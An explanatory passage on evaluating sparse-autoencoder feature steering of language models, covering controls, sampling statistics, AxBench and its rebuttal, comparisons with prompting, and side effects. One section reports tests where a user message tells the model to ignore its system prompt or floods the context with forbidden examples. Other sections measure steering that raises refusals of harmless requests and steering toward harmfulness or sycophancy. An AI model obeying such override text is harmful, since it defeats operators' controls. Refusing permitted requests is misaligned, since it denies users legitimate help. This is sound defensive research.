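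A random-feature control tests whether the choice of feature matters. It steers on the same prompts with features picked at random from the same SAE, preferably ones that fire about as often as the chosen feature. The random direction used earlier to check single features tests only whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Yang and colleagues use a third kind of control for steering vectors. They test the whole procedure by shuffling the examples that should define the concept and building a vector from the resulting meaningless groups.

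For a fair comparison, if you tried ten strengths for the chosen feature, you should also try ten for each random control feature. You also have to decide what to hold equal. If the changes to the vector are equally long, a random feature may barely affect the output and so be easy to beat. Kaneko and colleagues instead adjust the strength until every method shifts the model's output probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Matching on output shift is the stricter comparison here because it tests whether the change went in the right direction. Ideally, you would report both comparisons.

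One random feature isn't enough for comparison, since it might be related to the behaviour or unusually harmful. With 19 random features, a chosen feature that was no better than the others would rank first only 5% of the time. The average coherence of the output from the random features also shows how much damage to expect from a change of that size.

### Repeated sampling and reused prompts

Because a chat model usually samples its tokens at random, one reply per prompt gives a noisy result. You can draw several replies and average them. If you have $n$ prompts and draw $k$ replies to each, the squared standard error of the overall average is

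$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{nk}$$

The first variance measures how much prompts differ from one another, and the second measures how much replies to the same prompt differ. Drawing more replies per prompt reduces only the second term. With a hundred replies to each of five prompts, you can learn a lot about those five but little about other prompts.

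The same problem arises when a test reuses its questions for several behaviours. Suppose you ask 200 questions under each of 10 behaviours, which gives 2,000 answers, and half of them are correct. If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

But a question that is too hard for the model under "be funny" is probably too hard under "be formal". If the ten answers to a question always agreed, you would really have only 200 independent results, and the margin would be

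$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 6.9 \text{ points}$$

Most tests fall between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question and $m$ is the number of answers per question, dividing the total number of answers by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ gives the equivalent number of independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 364 independent ones, and the margin is about 5.1 points. A 3-point drop in accuracy could then easily be due to chance, although it would look convincing under the first calculation.

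You can also use a bootstrap to get the margin without estimating $\rho$. Software repeatedly draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all ten answers to each question it draws, and recalculates the average. The spread of these averages gives the margin. If the software draws single answers instead of whole questions, it treats the answers as independent and the margin is too small.

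Reusing the same questions helps when you compare a steered model with an unsteered one. Suppose steering makes 30 of 200 answers wrong that were right and corrects 10 others, so accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. If you treat the two runs as separate samples, the margin of error on the 10-point drop is about 9.7 points. If you compare the answers question by question, it is about 6 points, because the 160 questions with unchanged results no longer add noise.

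## Comparing steering with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering vectors

You need to compare steering with the cheapest method that gives the same behaviour, using the same inputs and scoring. Even if a feature makes a model funnier, does so more than 19 random features do and leaves the replies coherent, a customer has no reason to pay for it if adding "be funny" to the system prompt works just as well. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower test, a system prompt scored nearly four times as high as steering with one feature.

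### The alternatives

Prompting usually takes the fewest resources. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so it works on closed models too, and anyone can read the instructions. The main overhead is the extra tokens the model has to process with every request.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA, which needs less computing, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them.

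The third alternative is a steering vector that doesn't come from an SAE. The simplest kind is the difference in means. You run the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, collect the internal vectors at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ is the set of vectors from texts with the behaviour and $H^-$ the set from texts without it. If the vectors average (5, 2) on funny replies and (5, −1) on plain ones, $w$ is (0, 3), because subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two groups share. You then add a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream, as you would with a decoder direction. As with contrastive feature search, any other difference between the two groups, such as length, also ends up in $w$.

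Wu and colleagues trace the difference-in-means method to 2016, when researchers used it to change the attributes of generated images, and AI safety researchers took it up for language models from late 2023. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that researchers compute the means from the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, or the answer alone, and use either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. Two vectors called "difference in means" can therefore come from quite different data.

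### A weak prompt makes steering look good

Prompt quality matters as much as steering quality. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, gives an example from a sentiment-classification test on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers amplified a group of internal components that handle sentiment and repeated the test with four prompt templates. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

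| Prompt template | Without amplification | With amplification | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

Switching from the first template to the fourth gains 41 points without any intervention, yet a test using only the first template would make the intervention look like a breakthrough. The intervention's gain may shrink with better templates partly because scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise. Anyone who claims that steering beats prompting should publish the prompt and say how much effort went into it.

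### AxBench

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares twelve ways of steering on the same concepts. It covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of these four model-layer pairs, it uses 500 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For each concept, AxBench pairs 72 replies that contain the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, with 72 ordinary replies from the Gemma model. These examples cost less than a cent per concept.

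Each method was tested on 10 instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of requests to chatbots, with replies of up to 128 tokens generated at each of 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The reply's score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Five of the instructions were used to choose the strength, and the other five to score the method at that strength.

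GPT-4o-mini also wrote the prompts. For each concept, it generated instructions for Gemma to include the concept in its replies even where it seemed out of place, and it could add examples. These prompts are more careful than most users' first attempts, but each takes only one call to a cheap model.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
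| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (small trained edits to the internal vectors) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
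| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| LAT (main direction among differences between pairs of examples) | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| PCA (main direction of variation in the concept examples) | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
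| Vector trained only to make the concept replies likely | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

Prompting had the highest average score and won easily on the larger model. SAE features came seventh, behind a method that simply subtracts averages. Their average score was only 0.165. A reply with no zero on any rating scores at least 1, so at least 83% of the SAE-steered replies must have got a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency. Prompting wasn't reliable on the 2B model either, since by the same reasoning at least 27% of those replies got a zero on at least one rating.

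### Why SAEs ranked low

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of them, and such labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. This hurts SAEs more than the other methods, because LoRA and difference in means learn from examples of the concept as the label describes it, while an SAE feature's effect doesn't depend on its label. If the label is wrong, the feature scores zero for the concept however well it steers towards something else.

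To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also used the examples to pick the SAE feature that best told the two groups apart. Detection improved, with the chance that the feature scored a passage with the concept above one without it rising from about 70% to 92%, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe showed an even clearer gap, scoring 94% on detection and almost nothing on steering. Both results fit the distinction between input and output features, and they suggest that the benchmark used a poor method to choose SAE features for steering.

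Later work supports this. Arad and colleagues' output-score filter raised the SAE steering score to about 0.5 on the 9B model, which is better than ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But the size of the benefit varies. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports scores of only 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on three models with the same kind of filter, and somewhat higher scores with a filter based on how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token.

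Other explanations for the low scores have less support. The 2B tests used SAEs trained on the base model instead of the chat version, but the SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model were trained on the chat version and scored only a little higher. Clamping features instead of adding their vectors roughly halved the average score, to 0.088. Measuring each feature's maximum activation differently made almost no difference.

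AxBench favoured SAEs in one respect. It took every concept from an SAE's list of feature labels, so each concept had a matching feature, at least nominally. When a customer types "sound like a patient kindergarten teacher", the SAE may have no matching feature.

### The rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replace the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums gave their posts. The tagged posts form a large labelled dataset.

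For each feature and each post, the researchers calculate the share of tokens on which the feature fires. If the share is above a threshold, the feature "predicts" the tag. They score each match between a feature and a tag with a version of F1:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where both the feature and the tag indicate the topic, $FP$ the number where only the feature does, and $FN$ the number where only the tag does. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is about 10, so each false positive counts as much as ten misses. The researchers chose a heavy penalty because people often leave out a tag for something they mention only in passing. The penalty favours a high threshold, so that only posts that discuss a topic at length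 count as matches.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score of at least 0.001, then selected the best 50 of the remaining pairs, apparently for each forum and layer. They did this for eleven forums at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths from 100 to 575 and scored replies to 20 AlpacaEval instructions, choosing the strength for each pair by cross-validation.

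For example, when steered with an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking too much. This reply scored 1.5. When steered with a "China" feature, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which got full marks for the concept but zero overall.

On several forums, SAE steering matched AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6 but still scored below prompting. Most of that gap disappeared when only the concept rating was counted, so the shortfall is mainly in fluency and in answering the question. The method also worked at layer 17 and on four forums not used to tune it. It failed on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of public SAEs. This matters because Ember offered that model, although Goodfire trained its own SAE for it.

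### How far the two results can be compared

AxBench and the rebuttal differ most in the concepts they test. AxBench samples from the list of labels, good and bad, while the rebuttal keeps at most 550 feature-tag pairs per layer, from SAEs with about 131,000 features. The selection is fair because it doesn't use the steering scores, but it means the rebuttal estimates how well you would do if you first found the features that best match a known topic, while AxBench estimates how well you would do with a typical labelled feature.

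The tags are also easier than Neuronpedia's labels. Prompting scored higher on them, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. This weakens the main claim, because they took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new tags. If easier concepts helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too. LoRA was also far from the best fine-tuning method on the 9B model, where LoReFT scored about 0.77.

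The two papers contradict each other on how AxBench chose its steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, which would have seriously handicapped SAEs, and they present their own tuning for each feature as an improvement. But the AxBench paper says the strength was chosen "for each method independently for every concept", and it plots the spread of the best strengths for each method. There would be no spread if AxBench had used a single strength. Unless AxBench's code differs from its paper, Jørgensen and Hansen's description is wrong, and tuning each feature separately can't explain the difference in results.

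The amount of data used to choose the steering strength might explain some of the difference. AxBench chose among 14 strengths using five replies at each, while the rebuttal used 15 replies at each. With five replies, changing one reply's score from 0 to 1.5 moves the average by 0.3, which is more than the SAE's score. Noise in this choice hurts every method that has a strength to set, but not prompting.

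Scores can also differ between laboratories, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two papers means little. The unfiltered rerun by Arad and colleagues scored 0.10 higher than AxBench's original at one layer and 0.25 higher at the other. They had to draw a new sample of instructions because AxBench hadn't released its own. The rebuttal also uses different layers from AxBench, and it lists the judge as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another.

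The comparisons within the rebuttal are more reliable. Its pipeline beat 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels under the same set-up. The chosen features still steered better than random ones when the researchers used Neuronpedia labels instead of the new tags, so the tags weren't the only cause. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising given the evidence that detection is a poor guide to steering. One possible reason is that a feature that stays active through a whole post about baseball represents the post's topic, and so affects what comes next more than a feature for a single word does.

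Jørgensen and Hansen also say the judge missed concepts that were clearly present. In one example, a "cavalry" feature made the model write that a horse was ready to eat, and the judge gave the concept a 0. But this is the only one of their four published examples where a higher concept rating would have changed the overall score, because the other three also had a zero for fluency or for following the instruction. A small trial with Danish students found no clear bias for or against any method.

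### Using an SAE to improve another vector

An SAE can also improve a difference-in-means vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the irrelevant details that an average over a small dataset can pick up. They pass each example through an SAE and rank the features by how far their average activation differs between the two groups, relative to how much it varies within them. They multiply the activations of the top $k$ features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, leave the others unchanged, and add back the reconstruction error. They then compute the vector from the altered examples.

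Because everything after the encoder is linear, you can work out what this does to a difference in means. If $w$ is the plain vector, $\bar{a}^+_j$ and $\bar{a}^-_j$ are the average activations of feature $j$ in the two groups, and $d_j$ is its decoder direction, the new vector is

$$w' = w + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left(\bar{a}^+_j - \bar{a}^-_j\right) d_j$$

The method adds a large weighted sum of SAE features to the ordinary vector and removes nothing, so the name "denoising" is a little misleading. With a high $m$, the result is close to steering with $k$ features at once, each weighted by how well it separates the examples.

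Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts per concept. The success rate is the percentage of replies that show the behaviour with steering minus the percentage that show it without steering, so it can be negative. They also applied the method to the direction of a linear probe.

| Concept | Probe | Denoised probe | Difference in means | Denoised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
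| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Short-sighted reward | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

The denoised vector did better in all twelve comparisons. The paper reports gains of 4 to 16 points, but corrigibility improved by only 2 points with the difference in means, which is one reply out of 50. Denoising also allowed a choice among 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$, which the plain vectors didn't have. If the same prompts were used to choose the combination and to score it, some of the gain may be luck. Amplifying features outside the top $k$ generally lowered the success rate, which is better evidence that the choice of features matters. The experiment compares vectors only with other vectors, so it doesn't show whether a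 prompt would have done better. In most rows of the table, even the denoised vector changed fewer than a third of the replies.

### Is prompting an unfair comparison?

Jørgensen and Hansen note that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. The AxBench scores fit this. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the scores for SAE steering hardly changed.

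Comparing steering with prompting is fair for a customer, who benefits at no extra cost from training the developer has already done. The objection that it is unfair is stronger in research. If you want to know whether an SAE has found a direction that the model really uses for baseball, it doesn't matter that a prompt can also make the model talk about baseball. A random direction of the same size is a more useful comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen seem to accept this distinction. They call feature steering a form of controlled damage that is less useful in production but good for confirming what a feature does.

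Prompting's advantage may also have a mechanical cause. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of steering and examines how prompts change the model's internal vectors. Prompts tend to change the vectors strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. The paper proposes steering vectors whose strength varies by token and is estimated from the model's own activations. If this is right, part of prompting's advantage comes from how people apply steering vectors, and better software could close that part of the gap.

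Better training also improves steering vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on AxBench, trained steering vectors with a method called RePS. The method uses pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the first reply more likely and removing its direction makes the second more likely. They tested RePS on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025.

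| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| One vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

A single vector scored higher than the prompt on the smallest model and lower on the other three. The rise in scores from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 doesn't show that steering improved, because the Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts instead of 500 and allowed replies six times as long. Comparisons within each column are still fair, and a trained vector on Gemma 3 gets a little over 80% of the prompt's score. The Gemma 3 tests did not include SAE features, so they provide no direct evidence about a product like Auto Steer.

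### Can later text override the steering?

The best argument for steering over prompting may be that steering is harder to undo. A user can tell the model to ignore its system prompt. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) makes this argument about a company that steers its model's writing style to stop competitors from training on the outputs. A competitor controls the input but can't access the vector that the company adds.

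Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this directly. They used 20 rules that a program can check, similar to "include a telephone number in your response". They tried to stop the model from producing the behaviour each rule describes while the user's message told it to ignore the system prompt. The score again combines three ratings, with the concept rating reversed so that a high score means successful suppression.

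| Defence | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The vector did at least twice as well as either prompt. The researchers point out that the attack worked better on larger models, because a model that follows its prompt well also follows an attacker's instruction to disobey it.

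The vector's advantage over prompting depends on the attack. A second test on the 12B model filled the context with many examples of the forbidden behaviour. The vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the examples but only about as well as one placed after them, although the model tended to reveal a prompt placed there. Without any attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 on the 12B model and 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B. These results are a problem for Guide Labs' view of its own product, that steering has the stronger case in suppression. That seems to hold mainly when someone is trying to get round the prompt.

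Steering can also work against a hostile system prompt, as in Herbster and colleagues' honesty experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. They also restored good behaviour in the more recent Qwen3.6-27B and against prompts that told the model to be dismissive. In these cases the operator's own text is the problem, so adding a vector is a sensible second line of defence.

Text can still change how a steered model behaves. The vector stays in place, but the user's words change the activations it is added to. McKenzie and colleagues found that one added instruction made Llama 3.3 70B start over about four times as often while SAE features were steering it. The vectors that resisted attack on Gemma 3 were trained on examples of the exact rule they had to enforce. An SAE feature enters the residual stream in the same way, so it may share some of that resistance, but confirming this would require running the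 same attacks on the feature.

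## Testing for unwanted side effects

Steering that produces the behaviour you want is still a bad choice if it also makes the model worse at arithmetic or changes its answers about immigration. Researchers have seen both side effects from raising a single feature. In several studies, a general knowledge exam would not have detected the change.

### Why one feature changes more than one behaviour

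An SAE usually has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the decoder directions can't all be at right angles to each other. *Look Before You Steer* shows that if two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), adding $\alpha$ times one also moves the vector by about $\alpha c$ along the other. For 100 refusal-related features from a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the paper found an average cosine similarity of 0.39 between each feature and its closest neighbour. Steering at a strength of 10 with a feature that has that average similarity therefore moves the vector by about 4 along the neighbour's direction. In a 65,000-feature SAE at the same layer, the average was 0.55, so the vector would move by about 5.5.

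A feature can also do more than its label suggests, because the label comes from the texts that activate it. Raising a feature labelled "discrimination" might make replies more discriminatory or make the model warn about discrimination.

Finally, the later layers react to the edit. Let $u_j$ be the activation of some feature $j$ in a later layer, and let $\phi_j$ be the function that computes it from the vector $x$ at the steered layer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, estimates the change for small edits with a gradient, much as Guo and colleagues do when ranking features:

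$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(x)^{\top} d$$

If the gradient $\nabla\phi_j(x)$ has length 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the steering direction $d$, a strength of 10 moves the later feature by 1. The gradient depends on $x$, and therefore on the prompt, so an edit can have a side effect in one conversation but not in another.

### Anthropic's study of social bias

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 of the model's millions of features. Durmus (2024) lists them all in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*. They cover topics such as age stereotypes, working mothers, left-wing politics and neutrality, and a few less obvious ones such as Asian food.

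The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and ran every test on every feature, so a test of one feature's intended effect also checked the other features for side effects. MMLU and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research) measured capability. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and other multiple-choice questions covered abortion and immigration.

Accuracy on the two capability tests stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was similar for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. In an example from the appendix, they asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different strengths of a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one ending, which used "she", and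 added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

But bias and opinions changed a lot within the range where capability held. Moving the gender feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for pro-life views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points. The pro-life feature doesn't appear to fire on text about immigration, so reading its activating texts would not have revealed this side effect.

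Anthropic suggests that the model links the underlying concepts. That seems plausible, since people's opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in the text a model learns from. If so, prompts should have similar side effects, and they did. The appendix reports what happened when the researchers told the model what to think about abortion:

| Stance in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
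|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

Switching the prompt from "generally for" to "generally against" changed the abortion answers by 70 points and the immigration answers by 35, so the side effect was 50% of the main effect. For the pro-life feature, it was 43%. By this rough measure, steering was no less precise than prompting. However, linked opinions can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest prompt for abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the milder one.

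Raising the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A neutrality feature lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy.

The study has a few weaknesses. The researchers estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question, which they admit was noisy. The 29 features and 11 bias measures gave 319 combinations, and you would expect about 16 of them to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The largest effects are probably real, but the smaller ones need to be replicated. The software also steered the question's tokens as well as the reply's.

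### Raising refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and found that fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens while the model refused one clearly dangerous request. They tested candidates on 250 other prompts, chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently, and clamped it at 10 or 12.

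WildGuard and XSTest are sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Some harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" GSM8K is a set of school math problems. For comparison, the researchers tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before replying.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
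| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a clamp of 10, steering raised refusals on Wild Guard by 32 points for harmful requests and 35 points for harmless ones. The system prompt had smaller effects in nearly the same proportion, 11 points and 12 points. On XSTest, the system prompt caused more wrongful refusals than steering did. The two methods differed clearly on the other benchmarks, where steering lowered scores a great deal and the system prompt barely lowered them.

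Wrongful refusals matter more in a product whose users rarely ask for anything harmful. At the Wild Guard rates, if 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, clamping at 10 would block 32 more harmful requests and about 3,400 more harmless ones. The real number of wrongful refusals would probably be lower, because Wild Guard includes harmless prompts written to look suspicious.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model lost accuracy on the benchmarks without refusing any questions. Accuracy fell even in subjects such as mathematics, and on MMLU the model chose option C much more often than any other. This skew is easy to check for in any multiple-choice test, and it suggests that steering disrupts the model in a way that has little to do with refusal. To find out whether safety features were the cause, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. In some cases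 accuracy fell even further, and in one reply the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

The results depended heavily on steering strength. When the researchers clamped the refusal feature and a second feature at 12, the model refused 98.8% of harmful Wild Guard requests but also 90.3% of harmless ones, and it solved only 8.3% of GSM8K problems. With both features at 4, accuracy was 84.5% on GSM8K and 65.8% on MMLU, and one kind of automated attack succeeded 13% of the time instead of 54%. A setting too weak for general use may therefore still help against a specific threat.

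The choice of layer may partly explain the results. The team picked the sixth layer because the SAE had the lowest training loss there, and an edit that early passes through many later layers. But the pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B with a different SAE. Refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, refusals of harmless ones rose from 3.1% to 11.9%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. MMLU accuracy also fell in an independent test of Auto Steer.

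### Moving one safety behaviour and disturbing others

Tests of knowledge and mathematics can't detect a model that has started to flatter its users. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to become more harmful, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measured the effects on the other behaviours.

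The five steering methods (difference in means, affine concept editing, contrastive activation addition, PCA and LAT) all derive a direction from example texts, and none uses an SAE. The results therefore don't measure the side effects of SAE features, but they are a good guide to what to test because they show which behaviours tend to shift when someone changes a model's internal vectors.

Siu and colleagues call the unintended changes entanglement. If $y_i$ is the score on test $i$ before steering, $y_i'$ is the score afterwards and $N$ is the number of tests outside the target area, then

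$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i' - y_i)^2}$$

Squaring the changes in test scores stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as side effects. The measure can also hide a serious failure. If one of 16 scores changes by 40 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 10 points, the same as if every score had changed by 10. The individual scores are also needed to tell these cases apart.

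Steering changed social behaviours and moral and political judgement most, whatever the target. Entanglement in these areas peaked above 10% in Llama and at around 5% in the other two models, and in the worst case a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2%. This looks much better than the refusal results for Phi-3 Mini, but the researchers had filtered out settings that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Also, one of the two reasoning tests was GPQA, whose expert-level questions are so hard for small models that their scores probably had little room to fall.

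The direction of a side effect was hard to predict, so a test of one tool on one model is weak evidence about another combination. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Steering models to answer harmful requests damaged Llama's moral judgement but barely affected Qwen's. Even two methods with the same target on the same model could differ. Steering Llama to stop inventing facts also reduced contradictions of the supplied text when done with PCA, but increased them when done with contrastive activation addition.

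Removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement. Steering only when a condition held brought entanglement back down, and it did so without reducing effectiveness when the target was harmfulness. Conditional steering worked badly for bias, probably because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so steering switched on too often. Even with conditional steering, Llama became much more biased and partly willing to answer harmful requests in one test of steering against hallucination.

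### Predicting side effects before steering

It would save a lot of testing if you could tell from a feature's properties how messy its effects would be. Duan attempted this for 300 features in each of four models. He added each direction at a strength of 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two things:

- Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the model's next-token scores on one passage and the average change over all passages. It is high if the feature has a similar effect everywhere.
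- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

His predictors, which could be measured without steering, included how crowded the feature's decoder direction is, the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors, how often other features fire alongside it, and its direct effect on the next-token scores. A regression on these properties ranked features that were not used to fit it. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of disturbed features was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The best predictor differed between models, so you would have to refit the regression for yours.

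Duan then used the predictions to pick a "clean" and a "messy" group of 25 to 32 unseen features from each model, and steered with them on new passages:

| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
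| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

For Llama, picking the clean group reduced collateral by about a quarter, a useful reduction for a check that requires no steering once the regression is fitted. With a dictionary four times as wide, picking the clean group improved stability instead of collateral, and the benefit was less reliable. Stability was also low in both Llama groups. At a stability of 0.22, the effect on one passage has little in common with the average effect, so side-effect tests need a wide variety of prompts.

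More importantly, disturbing a feature doesn't necessarily cause unwanted behaviour. If you raise a humour feature, later features for jokes should move, and this method counts those changes as collateral. A strength of 1 is also low compared with the 8.5 that Louapre needed to get Llama 3.1 8B to talk about the Eiffel Tower, although the SAEs differ. In GPT-2, the clean group's advantage in collateral was already weaker at a strength of 2. Nobody has shown that these predictions can identify features that can be steered without harming a model's arithmetic or political neutrality.

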